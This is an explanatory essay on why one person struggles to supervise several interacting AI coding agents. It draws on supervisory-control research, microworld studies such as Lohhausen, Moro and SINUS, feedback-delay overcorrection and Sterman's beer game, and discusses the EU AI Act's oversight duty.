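# Human limits in supervising many interacting AI agents at once

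## What it means to supervise several linked processes

In supervisory control, a person directs processes that otherwise run by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as starting, monitoring and adjusting such processes through a computer that handles the detail. Power-station operators do this, as do pilots using autopilot and programmers who hand tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step instruction. Supervising gets harder when one person has several processes running at once and a change in one alters another.

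Many programmers now supervise several AI agents at once. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers at work for *The Work Behind Delegation*. One said that after briefing an agent, "while waiting I go on to another round of planning and instructing." Laws and company policies rely on human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. If one person can't keep track of several agents whose work interacts, that safeguard is weaker than it appears.

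### The supervisor's cycle

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's job into five repeating steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience in order to plan better. The steps feed back on one another at different speeds. Small adjustments happen during monitoring, with little or no delay. An intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons take the longest to reach the next plan. A later version of the list, on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society page, adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis matters for linked processes because the process that shows the symptom may not be the one with the fault.

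When there are several processes, planning also includes dividing the work among them. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which presents an interface for developers who run coding agents in parallel, therefore groups planning and teaching as "coordination" and puts monitoring and intervening under a second heading. Some of its participants compared the job to managing people, such as matching research assistants to tasks by background. The comparison is old. Sheridan and Hennessy trace the term "supervisory control" to the likeness between automated subsystems and human staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary.

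Park and colleagues revised the cycle for coding agents, which the older version fits only loosely. Developers write a plan in ordinary language and the agent acts on it directly, so planning and first instruction become one step. Reviewing finished work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring, becomes a separate step. After the review, a developer either sends the agent a correction or fixes the fault by hand. Some then record the lesson in a file of standing instructions for later tasks. Park and colleagues also added a step called Wait, in which the agent runs while the developer attends to something else. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), another study of developers, sorts the same work by its timing: setting limits before the agent starts, planning jointly with it, watching in real time, and reviewing afterwards.

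The cycles can overlap because each includes some waiting. A person supervising three agents may be planning work for one and halfway through reviewing the second's work, while the third has been stuck for twenty minutes.

Someone who edits a database by hand knows what has just changed because she changed it, while a supervisor knows what she asked for and what the screen shows. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in the system at once and that she acts in bursts.

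Supervising several linked processes also differs from checking one finished answer, which doesn't change while somebody reads it. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people overseeing older AI systems judged a single output, such as a risk score, while an agent takes many intermediate actions, faster than its user can meaningfully review them. Some of those actions alter files or data before anyone has looked.

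### Oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes several of these steps a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. The article sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, although a regulator could argue that an overloaded person cannot oversee them effectively. Its only rule about numbers is that, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

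As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. It was to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Lawmakers made these changes because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the national authorities in time. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published and the others are still in development.

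The AI Act's human oversight duty applies to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and the safety components of critical infrastructure among them. Ordinary software development is not listed, so a programmer supervising several coding agents will mostly be working under company policy and the agents' own approval prompts.

### A running example

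Suppose a company keeps its customers' details in a database, and one person supervises three coding agents. The first changes the database. The second changes the web pages that read from it. The third maintains the tests, which are programs that load the pages and check what appears on them.

At 10:00 the first agent, which was told to tidy the customer records, renames a field from "phone" to "phone_number". The new name is fine, but the pages still look up "phone", so they break. A full run of the tests takes an hour, so the supervisor first sees a problem at 11:00. Until then, the latest result on her screen is a pass from a run that began before the rename.

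The terms used here apply equally to factories and aircraft. A *process* is any work that continues without the supervisor being involved in every step; here there are three. *Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one process changes another. The database and the pages are tightly coupled through the field name. If the second agent had been writing help text instead, the coupling would have been close to zero and the rename would have done no harm.

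A *side effect* is a change that an action causes in a variable it was not aimed at. The broken pages are a side effect of the rename. *Feedback delay* is the time between an action and the moment someone can observe its result, in this case an hour. Repairs have the same delay. If the supervisor tells the second agent at 11:05 to use the new name, she will not know before 12:05 whether that worked.

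The last pair of terms is *stock* and *flow*. A stock is an amount that has built up, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to it or drains it. Changes awaiting the supervisor's review are a stock. If the three agents together finish twelve changes an hour and she reviews nine, the pile grows by three an hour and holds 24 after an eight-hour day. If she then speeds up to twelve an hour, the pile stops growing but stays at 24. To shrink it, she has to review changes faster than the agents finish them, or slow the agents down.

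### Microworlds

Psychologists study how people handle such systems with *microworlds*, computer simulations of linked variables that a participant controls over time. Hundertmark, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *System structure and cognitive ability as predictors of performance*, used a small one. They told students that they were running experiments in a biology laboratory. The screen showed one or two substances with invented names, such as "Dilarin", and one or two characteristics of a cell culture, such as its sensitivity to temperature. Participants raised or lowered the dose with buttons, clicked to the next turn, and saw how the culture had responded. They had a minute and a half to explore, then two rounds of up to 20 turns each in which they had to bring the culture to target values and hold it there.

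The equations that link doses to results stay hidden, and participants have to work them out by trying things. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, gives an example with two inputs, A and B, which the participant sets, and two outputs, Y and Z, which she can only influence:

next Y = 2 × A

next Z = 3 × A − 2 × B + 0.5 × Y + 0.9 × Z

If every variable starts at zero and the participant sets A to 10 for a single turn, Y rises to 20 and Z to 30. When she then sets A back to zero, Y falls to zero at once, but Z rises to 37. This is because Z keeps nine-tenths of its old value, an effect Funke calls "eigendynamic", and also gains half of the old Y. Z starts to decline only on the following turn, when it falls to 33.3. If she wanted to move Z, the jump in Y was a side effect that then fed back into Z. So even a system with four variables and two lines of arithmetic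 keeps changing after the person has stopped acting.

Experimenters can't put fifty beginners in turn in charge of a real town or chemical plant, so they use simulations called microworlds. In a field study, each manager faces a different problem, and a classic laboratory puzzle doesn't change while the participant thinks. Funke reports the argument of Berndt Brehmer and Dietrich Dörner, two founders of the field, that microworlds offer a middle course because they keep many features of real tasks and let experimenters systematically control what varies. He also complains that researchers built their systems one at a time and in such different ways that it is often unclear whether a finding comes from the factor under study or from a peculiarity of the task. This is a reason to give more weight to errors that appear in several dissimilar microworlds than to a striking result from one.

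### Where the research comes from

Microworld research developed in two main traditions. In Germany, Dörner introduced the idea of *complex problem solving* in the mid-1970s, partly because intelligence tests predicted poorly how people cope with everyday problems. In his best-known microworld, Lohhausen, the participant acted as mayor of a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. Dörner and his colleagues characterised such problems by five features: many variables, connections among them, change over time, hidden information, and conflicting goals. Funke later reduced the list to connections and change. In his view, the experimenter chooses whether to hide information or set conflicting goals, and could do either in a static puzzle too.

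The other tradition, *dynamic decision making*, developed in the United States and Sweden. In 1962, the American psychologist Ward Edwards drew attention to sequences of choices in which each choice is informed by the results of earlier ones. Brehmer, working in Sweden, defined the field by decisions that depend on one another, made in real time, in a world that changes both on its own and in response to them. The engineer Jay Forrester began a closely related field, *system dynamics*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. Its practitioners model companies and economies as stocks, flows and delays, and some turned their models into experiments with human players.

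In *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, Gonzalez (2025) argues that the two traditions, which people often treat as one, share environments and methods but not explanations. The main German theory covers motivation and emotion as well as thought, and Gonzalez considers it too imprecise to turn into an algorithm. Her own theory is a computational account of memory in which people choose what worked in similar past situations and update when they get feedback. She also distinguishes a system's structural complexity, roughly how many elements it has, from its dynamic complexity, which comes from how choices and their effects depend on one another over time, often with a delay. The three coding agents form a structurally small system, and most of the difficulty in supervising them is dynamic.

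Supervisory control developed separately, among engineers and psychologists who studied the operators of automated machines. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan were writing about it in 1967. By 1983, when the workshop behind Sheridan and Hennessy's volume was held in Florida, the field covered aircraft, spacecraft, ships, undersea vehicles, chemical plants, power stations and factory robots. These researchers were interested early on in what they called fanning out, where one supervisor and one computer direct many lower-level controllers. Their list of what makes such a system complex included the number of subsystems, the time that information or control takes to travel, and the amount of coupling, which is similar to what the microworld researchers had arrived at.

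The two literatures still differ in whom they study and what those people do. A microworld participant is usually a novice who sets the variables herself, without an automated helper. Sheridan and Hennessy held that research on supervisory control needs experienced subjects, and the operators they had in mind supervise machines that do much of the controlling. A person with three coding agents must deal with coupled variables, as in the first literature, through semi-independent subordinates, as in the second, so neither literature fully describes her situation.

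A further objection to applying the older work to AI agents is that Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, points out. Whether a tank is overheating has a definite answer, but two competent programmers can disagree about whether an agent's change is a good one. The objection seems right, and it applies most to results about how well supervisors *judge* a process. It matters less where the difficulty lies in delay, coupling or divided attention. The supervisor in the example would have waited an hour for her test results even if everyone agreed on what a working page looks like.

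## How people miss the side effects of their actions

The supervisor in the running example asked for tidier customer records and got them, but the cleanup also broke some web pages. Participants in microworlds similarly change the variable they are targeting but overlook what else changes with it, sometimes until the damage cannot be repaired.

### The mayors of Lohhausen

Lohhausen, Dörner's simulated town, had a municipal watch factory, a bank, shops and medical practices. Each participant governed it as mayor for ten simulated years. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog summary of his book *The Logic of Failure*, 48 people took part and many of them ruined the town's economy. Buchner (1995) describes the procedure in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*. Each mayor came to eight two-hour sessions. The experimenters deliberately kept the goal vague,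 asking only that the town prosper. Instead of using the computer themselves, the mayors put questions to an experimenter, who looked up the answers and typed in the measures they chose.

Dörner's (1983) lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and acting in uncertainty and complexity") compared the very best mayors with the very worst. All of them had started with the same mix of large and small problems, including youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles. The good mayors decided what they wanted for the town and set a few priorities, so their decisions were similar from one session to the next. The poor mayors ran what Dörner called a repair service, taking up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared.

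The good and poor mayors asked similar questions at first, but later the good mayors asked fewer and more detailed ones. They also tended to restate the answers in their own words, for instance turning "353" into "so 353 school-leavers have no training place". They stayed with a topic for long stretches, going into its details and then returning to the main question. Poor mayors either skipped from topic to topic or got stuck on one detail.

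The poor mayors made fewer decisions than the good ones, both overall and for each goal. A good mayor who wanted to relieve the housing shortage would add financing measures to the building programme. The poor mayors made decisions without such supporting measures. This difference matters most for side effects, because people often use a supporting measure to deal with the consequences of the main one before they arrive.

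These contrasts describe what failing mayors did, but it is harder to say why they failed. Comparing extremes exaggerates how much most participants differed. Failure may also have caused the behavior, since a mayor whose town is collapsing has more conspicuous problems to chase. The ranking of the mayors is also open to dispute. In *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, Funke (1993) questions what the sum of a town's jobs, energy use and money in the bank would measure.

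Dörner attributed much of the difference to self-confidence and said that intelligence and education didn't explain it. Neither claim has held up well. Buchner reports that people's answers to a questionnaire on their sense of control matched their performance much better when they filled it in after the task, which suggests that they were remembering how it had gone. Strohhecker reports in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* that later studies with more finely divided intelligence tests did find a moderate link between intelligence and performance in complex simulations.

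The Lohhausen study also tested whether training helped. One group of mayors had lessons in general strategy, another had more concrete tactical advice and a third had neither (Funke, 1995, *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*). The trained mayors found the training helpful but controlled the town no better than the others.

### Moro and Tanaland

Moro, a smaller microworld from the same school, shows more plainly how a sensible action causes damage elsewhere. Participants play an aid worker who has 20 simulated years to improve the lives of about 500 semi-nomads at the southern edge of the Sahel. The semi-nomads live on millet and cattle, and tsetse flies spread a disease among the cattle. The simulation has 65 variables, and participants can ask about 45 of them. They can take 25 kinds of action, but they get no list and have to think of measures themselves.

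*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes a team whose briefing mentioned too little water and too many flies. Without discussing goals, the team drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. Both measures worked, and the cattle herd grew. The larger herd then ate all the grass, and the vegetation could not recover. Anyone who had checked only water, flies and cattle in the first years would have called the programme a success, but the outcome depended on the pasture, which the team had not set out to change.

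Tanaland, an earlier simulation, gave each participant power over farming, irrigation and medical care in a fictional African region. According to a review of *The Logic of Failure* on Assetivity's plant-maintenance website, the average participant's decisions led to an irreversible famine.

### Twenty-four errors

Dörner and Güss listed 24 kinds of mistakes they saw in three microworlds, arranged by the stage of problem solving at which each occurs. Besides Moro, they used ChocoFine, which simulates a chocolate company in Vienna with more than 1,000 variables, and WinFire, in which the participant commands fire engines and helicopters for about 15 minutes.

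| Stage | Errors, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | Denying that it exists; reusing a plan because it worked before; waiting because nothing is wrong yet; looking too coarsely |
| Defining goals | Planning for present conditions only; letting a private aim take over |
| Gathering information | Collecting detail without end; misreading what a number means; ignoring findings that contradict a decision |
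| Explaining and predicting | Generalising from one event; skipping the search for causes; treating linked variables as separate; blaming the wrong cause; trusting an over-simple hypothesis; copying a case that differs in important ways |
| Planning and acting | Following a fixed procedure regardless; making drastic cuts to look decisive; putting decisions off; over-planning; acting without a plan; attending to one problem only; giving in to the group |
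| Evaluating | Overconfidence; acting without checking the result |

The list is based on observations of 75 German and Austrian managers on training courses, who played Moro, ChocoFine or both in small groups; 535 students from five countries, who played WinFire alone; and 114 German and American students, who played Moro alone. The two researchers watched, took notes and asked the WinFire players to think aloud. They illustrate each error with one case, but do not count how often each occurred or say whether managers made fewer errors than students. The list is therefore good evidence that people make these mistakes, but it doesn't show which ones are common.

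Four of the patterns account for most of the trouble with side effects, and the cases show how each one develops.

One Moro team planned its cattle herd as if nothing else affected it. The people slaughtered 150 cattle a year, and the team assumed that herds grow by 25 per cent a year. A thousand cattle would then produce 250 calves, more than enough, so the team kept a thousand, sold the rest and had plenty of money for a while. It overlooked that young cattle do not breed, that sleeping sickness kills some of the herd, and that a growing population eats more beef. The herd shrank sharply, and the team had to spend heavily to bring it back to the 2,800 or so that it needed.

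Other participants, like Lohhausen's repair-service mayors, choose what to work on based on complaints. Moro makes this more likely because the program issues alarm messages and complaints, which the experimenter reads aloud. Alarms come only when conditions have already worsened considerably, so participants who wait for them learn of overgrazing late. Complaints also tend to describe a symptom. The team with the wells responded to exactly the two problems in its briefing.

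People who don't check the results of their actions can fail to benefit even when those actions work. One team paid nutrition specialists to change what the Moros ate. The Moros ate less beef as a result, so the team could have sold more cattle, but it had moved on to other problems and didn't check. Dörner and Güss call this "ballistic action", because a cannonball can't be steered after it is fired. People can also check the result and misread it. A team that had been spraying against tsetse flies saw the count go from about 30,000 to 30,500, decided the insecticide was useless and stopped. The spraying had been keeping the number of flies steady, and when it stopped the number rose, with catastrophic results for the cattle.

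In the fourth pattern, which Dörner saw in the mayors who performed poorly, people either jump between topics or become absorbed in one. A WinFire player announced that he would deal with one fire first. He sent trucks and helicopters to it and cut down trees around it while two other fires spread towards the towns, until one of them was too big for the units he had. Some Moro groups became absorbed in preparation instead, and spent the first 90 minutes of the three-hour exercise gathering information before making any decisions.

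Dörner and Güss think the main cause of these errors is motivational. People protect a feeling of competence, and each error brings some relief because it lets them do something they can manage, as when a player puts out a small fire or a manager draws up a table of figures. This is plausible for the firefighter, who could hardly have failed to see bright flames on a dark green screen. But the researchers inferred the motives from watching people, and someone with too much to keep track of would often behave the same way. If the theory is right, teaching people about the errors might do little, as it did in Lohhausen. A follow-up by Hermida and Güss, *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, is a little more hopeful. In it, 76 people played ChocoFine and 99 played WinFire, and half of the participants received short training on 16 frequent errors. Hermida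 and Güss claim only some evidence that the training worked.

### Measuring side effects in a small system

With more than 2,000 variables, as in Lohhausen, no one can say what the best decision would have been, or which link a participant failed to see. Funke's answer was to build systems from a single equation:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the list of the system's variables at turn t, and u(t) is the list of things the participant sets on that turn. (Funke writes y for the first and x for the second.) A and B are tables of numbers. Each row of A shows how much each variable at this turn contributes to one variable at the next. The diagonal entries show how much of a variable's own value carries over, like the 0.9 for Z in Funke's four-variable example. A diagonal entry of 1 means that the variable keeps its value if nothing else affects it. The off-diagonal entries show how much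 one variable affects another, and these are the side effects that Funke varied. B shows how the participant's actions affect the variables, so an action with two non-zero entries in its column of B changes two variables at once.

His main system, SINUS, concerns creatures on a distant planet, with invented names so that nobody can bring in outside knowledge. The participant sets the numbers of Ölschen, Mukern and Raskeln, and these affect the numbers of Gaseln, Schmorken and Sisen:

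next Gaseln = 10 × Ölschen + Gaseln

next Schmorken = 3 × Raskeln + Schmorken + 0.2 × Sisen

next Sisen = 2 × Mukern + 0.5 × Raskeln + 0.9 × Sisen

Funke prints a screen that shows how a participant experiences this. In week 1 there are 900 Schmorken and 300 Sisen, and the participant has set Raskeln to −1, which should lower the Schmorken by 3. Instead, they rise to 957 in week 2, because a link the participant cannot see adds a fifth of the number of Sisen, or 60. By week 3 there are 1,013 Schmorken, and the participant lowers Raskeln to −5, which slows the rise without stopping it. With 300 Sisen, holding the Schmorken level would take a setting of −20. That setting would also remove ten Sisen a week through the 0.5 in the last equation, so the right setting would soon change. A participant who thinks only about Raskeln and Schmorken will keep being surprised by the results, even while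 adjusting the correct control.

In most of the SINUS experiments, participants had four blocks of seven turns to explore, and in a fifth block they had to reach target values and hold them. Funke scored how far they ended up from the targets (lower is better) and how well they could draw the links between the variables (higher is better). The distance score is logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the distance.

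Funke tested side effects by giving 24 male students, eight to a group, SINUS with none, one or two of these off-diagonal links. In this experiment he limited exploration by time, to 15 minutes a block. Control worsened from a score of 2.39 with no side effect to 2.86 with one and 4.72 with two. The diagram scores were 1.14, 1.26 and 0.77. So one side effect did little harm and two did a lot. Funke concludes that side effects damage both understanding and control, but the evidence on understanding is weaker. A direct comparison of the three groups' diagrams found no significant difference, and only a separate analysis of the path from side effects to knowledge found a significant effect.

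A second experiment, with 24 men doing civilian service, varied how many of the creatures changed by themselves. The control scores were 3.86, 3.70 and 5.18 with none, one and two such creatures, but the diagrams were about equally good in all three groups. People could apparently see that a population was growing or shrinking by itself and still fail to steer it. With side effects, the difficulty seems to start earlier, with discovering that the link exists.

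Funke used a significance threshold of 0.10, where psychologists normally use 0.05. The effect of side effects on control also meets the stricter threshold, while the effect of the variables' own dynamics narrowly misses it. With eight people to a group, each of these two experiments had only about an even chance of detecting a large effect. The middle group in each experiment faced the same equations, yet one averaged 2.86 and the other 3.70. That gap must come from the different people, the different procedure or luck. It is bigger than the harm done by the first side effect, but less than half the harm done by the second. Only the harm done by the second side effect is therefore large enough to take seriously. Funke wrote in *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* that replications in the field were largely missing.

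People who miss a side effect usually find another explanation for its results. Funke reports an analysis by Horst Müller, who found that few participants correctly understood the side effects. The others explained the same numbers with a simpler causal path that did not exist, which Müller called a compensatory assumption. For example, a SINUS player might decide that Schmorken multiply on their own, and this explanation can fit everything on the screen until the number of Sisen changes.

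Familiar labels make this worse. Funke interviewed 32 students about pollution from used motor oil and built a system from the links most of them believed in. He then gave 80 other students either that system or one with two of the effects reversed. Among those who had to control all four outcomes, the mean score was 4.10 with the expected links and 8.28 with the reversed ones. Buchner describes an experiment by Jens Beckmann in which participants learned a good deal about a system when it appeared as an abstract machine with dials and gauges. They learned nothing when the same equations appeared as a cherry tree that needed water, light and warmth, presumably because they thought they already knew how trees work.

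Another of Funke's experiments tested whether people have to act on a system to understand it. Half of the 32 students explored SINUS by intervening, and each of the others watched a replay of one intervener's session, so both groups saw the same numbers. The interveners later controlled the system better, but the observers drew better diagrams. Half of the students in each group also had to predict the next state as they went along, and their diagrams scored clearly higher than those of the other students, at 1.02 against 0.57. A supervisor of AI agents both acts and watches, so it is hard to say which group she resembles. The finding about prediction is easier to apply, since she can ask herself what else an instruction will change before she sends it.

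### When repairs breed faults

A supervisor who misses the side effects of her fixes can keep creating new faults, however hard she works. Suppose that each fault she fixes in the database creates, on average, *a* new faults in the web pages, and each fault she fixes in the pages creates *b* new faults in the database. She clears one completely before turning to the other. If she starts with ten faults in the database and fixes them all, she then finds 10 × *a* faults in the pages. Fixing those creates 10 × *a* × *b* faults in the database, so each round multiplies the number of database faults by *ab*.

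If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, fixing ten faults creates five in the pages, fixing those creates 2.5 in the database, and the number of faults soon shrinks toward zero. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1.0, fixing ten faults creates twelve in the pages, and fixing those creates twelve in the database. She has then fixed 22 faults and has twelve left, two more than she began with. In Funke's terms, *a* and *b* are the system's two off-diagonal entries, and the diagonal entries are zero because each process by itself is perfectly repairable.

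| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Page faults halfway through round 1 | Database faults after round 1 | Database faults after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 30 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 12 | 12 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 12.5 | 19.5 |

The number of faults halfway through can make the situation look worse or better than it is. In the second row, ten faults have become thirty although the repairs are working, while in the last row ten have become five although the situation is getting worse. She can tell these cases apart only by the product of the two numbers, which she cannot learn by watching one process.

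Even when *ab* is below 1, the work can take far more repairs than there were faults at the start. Clearing ten faults takes 20 repairs in all if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and 100 if both are 0.9.

Lowering *a* or *b* helps, but fixing the faults in a different order does not, because each repair still leaves the same average number of new ones. If the agent that renames the field also updates every page that looks it up, as a single change, then *a* for that repair is close to zero. Real values would vary, because a supervisor may get more careful as she learns where the links are, or more careless as the list grows. The figures here are invented, but the threshold at 1 does not depend on them.

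### What the three-agent supervisor should miss

These findings suggest what the person with the database, page and test agents might miss. On the morning of the rename, for example, a monthly mailing program that no test covers might also read the old "phone" field. The tests would pass once the page agent switched to the new name, but the mailing program would still be broken, and nothing on her screen would show it.

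The prediction is that she will miss more faults that her instructions cause in another agent's work than equally serious faults in the work those instructions were about. The gap should be widest when the affected part raises no alarm and its name gives no hint that it depends on what she changed. It should widen further while she is repairing an obvious problem, as it did for the firefighter. It should also grow sharply when there are two hidden links instead of one, if Funke's result holds outside SINUS. When she notices a fault, she will probably blame the agent whose work it appears in. After the rename, she would conclude that the page agent is unreliable, a compensatory assumption like Müller's, and might waste the next hour rewriting its instructions.

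An experimenter could test this with planted faults. Several dozen programmers would each supervise the three agents for a morning. Half of the faults would appear in the process the programmer had just changed and half in another process, matched for severity. Some faults in each half would trigger a failing test. The experimenter would record which faults each programmer found, how long it took and which agent she blamed. At the end, each programmer would draw what depends on what. In one version of the test, results should come back at once, because delays cause errors of their own; Diehl and Sterman studied delays and side effects together. The prediction would be wrong if programmers found faults that triggered no failing test as often and as quickly in the other process as in the one they had changed. That could well happen, since microworld players are mostly novices and their scores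 may not carry over to people who know their own code. If the prediction is right, the programmers with the most accurate drawings should also find the most faults, just as players who knew more about the links in SINUS tended to control it better.

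## How delays lead to overcorrection

At 11:05 the supervisor in the running example tells the page agent to use the new field name. A full run of the tests takes an hour, so at 11:25 and 11:45 her screen still shows the old failures. If she concludes each time that the instruction did not work and sends another, probably more forceful one, she will have made three corrections for one fault by the time the first result arrives. This is *overcorrection*, a correction larger than the error requires. It often happens because people lose track of *pending corrections*, actions they have taken whose effects have not yet appeared.

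Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, illustrates the problem with a carpenter and a hungry diner. A carpenter can safely follow the rule "if the nail still sticks out, hit it again" because he sees the effect of each blow at once. A diner who followed the same rule would order another dinner every time the waiter passed until the first one arrived. Nobody does this in a restaurant, but many cooks have burned a meal because an electric ring stays hot after they turn it off.

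### Why a sensible correction starts a swing

Suppose a margin on one of the web pages is 10 pixels too wide. The supervisor looks at the page every twenty minutes and asks the page agent to remove 80 per cent of whatever excess she sees. Each change takes an hour to reach her screen. At the first look she asks for a cut of 8 pixels, which would be a good first step if she then waited. But the page looks the same at twenty and forty minutes, so she asks for 8 more each time. The three cuts arrive one after another and leave the margin 14 pixels too narrow. Her attempts to widen it also take effect late, and each swing is bigger than the one before.

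| Minutes | Error in pixels if she ignores pending corrections | Error in pixels if she subtracts them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 80 | −6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | −14 | 0.08 |
| 120 | −15.6 | 0.02 |
| 140 | −10.8 | 0.00 |
| 160 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| 180 | 12.9 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 21.5 | 0.00 |

In the right-hand column, she keeps track of corrections that have not yet taken effect. At the second look she still sees an error of 10, but she remembers that a cut of 8 is on its way, so she treats the error as 2 and asks for a further cut of only 1.6. She still corrects 80 per cent of the remaining error each time, and the margin settles without overshooting.

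The general case needs three symbols. Let e(t) be the error at look number t, *k* the share of the error she corrects each time, and *d* the number of extra looks she must wait for a correction to show. If *d* is 0, a correction shows at the very next look. In the example *d* is 2. Her correction, and the error that follows from it, are then

u(t) = −k e(t)

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−d)

To find out when the error dies away, try a solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ, in which each look multiplies the error by a fixed number z. Substituting this into the second equation gives

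z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0

The error dies away if every solution z has a size below 1. As *k* rises from zero, solutions first reach size 1 when *k* equals 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), so corrections settle only if *k* lies between 0 and that value. The upper limit is 2 when *d* is 0, 1 when *d* is 1, 0.618 when *d* is 2, and 0.445 when *d* is 3. The supervisor's *k* of 0.8 would have been safe with no extra delay or a delay of one extra look, but it is above the limit for two.

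By the same calculation, one full cycle of the swings at the limit takes 4*d* + 2 looks, which is ten looks or 200 minutes in the example. For any *d* of 1 or more, the cycle lasts between three and four times as long as the delay.

Checking more often makes things worse if she makes a correction every time. If she checked every ten minutes, the same one-hour delay would mean five extra looks, and the limit would drop to 0.28. If she checked once an hour, *d* would be 0 and her 80 per cent corrections would reduce the error from 10 to 2 to 0.4. She could also keep checking every twenty minutes but make much smaller corrections. With *k* below about 0.15, the margin would never overshoot, but it would still be more than a pixel too wide after 200 minutes. Subtracting pending corrections gives the fastest result, but she has to know what she has already asked for and be right that it will work.

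### The beer game

Sterman's best-known test of whether people keep count is the beer distribution game, which management teachers had been using for nearly thirty years when he analysed it. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week every player receives orders from the customer below, ships what beer they have, and orders more from the supplier above. Orders and shipments both take time to move along the chain, so a retailer, wholesaler or distributor waits at least four weeks for a delivery. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owes but cannot ship costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other.

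In the game, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. Players overreacted to this single increase. Retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week, and factories' at 32. Stocks ran out, then rose far above the level anyone wanted, in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, against a benchmark of $204.

Sterman found that benchmark by simulating the game with a simple ordering rule and picking the settings with the lowest cost. The rule used only information the players had, but the comparison is still a little harsh because he could rerun the game until he found the best settings, while the players had one attempt.

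He then fitted the same kind of rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, like *k* in the margin example, and β is the share of pending orders that the player takes into account. If β is 0, the player ignores each order until the beer arrives. The best settings in the simulation were 1 for both. The players averaged 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. The fitted rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the average player's orders. It can describe what the players did well even if none of them calculated anything like it.

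Two of the factory players show the effect of β. Grizzly's factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. Facing a shortage and a three-week delay, this player ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer each week for three weeks before any of it arrived. Orders reached 50 cases a week, although the distributor had never asked for more than 20, and the factory later held 69 cases that it could not sell. A three-week delay corresponds to a *d* of 2, so Grizzly's α of 0.65 was just over the limit of 0.618. On the Suds team, the distributor's orders rose to 50, but the factory player counted all pending orders and closed only 35 per cent of the gap each week, and the factory's orders rose less than the distributor's had.

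The average α of 0.26 is well under the limit of 0.445 for a four-week delay. By the margin formula, an average player who ignored all pending orders would have overshot and then settled if the supplier had always had beer. But suppliers ran out when a player's large orders emptied their shelves, and the longer wait made the same ordering habit less stable. So part of the trouble came from players who were each only moderately careless.

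After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch customer demand. Most drew it rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings, and some refused to believe the true figures. When he asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. A perfect forecast would not have helped the Grizzly factory much, because its player would still have ordered the same beer three times.

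These figures come from 11 of 48 games. Sterman discarded the others because the players had made too many errors in their paper records. Players in the discarded games tended to do slightly worse, so those in the sample probably did better than usual.

### One player with full information

Beer-game players could not see what customers wanted or what their teammates were planning, so they may have lacked information more than judgement. Sterman removed that limitation in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* by using a game for one person. The screen showed every variable, including the orders still under construction, and there was no time limit. The 49 players included students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), professional economists and several company presidents. Each managed the part of an economy that makes capital goods, such as machinery, and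 decided only how much new capital to order each turn for the sector's own factories.

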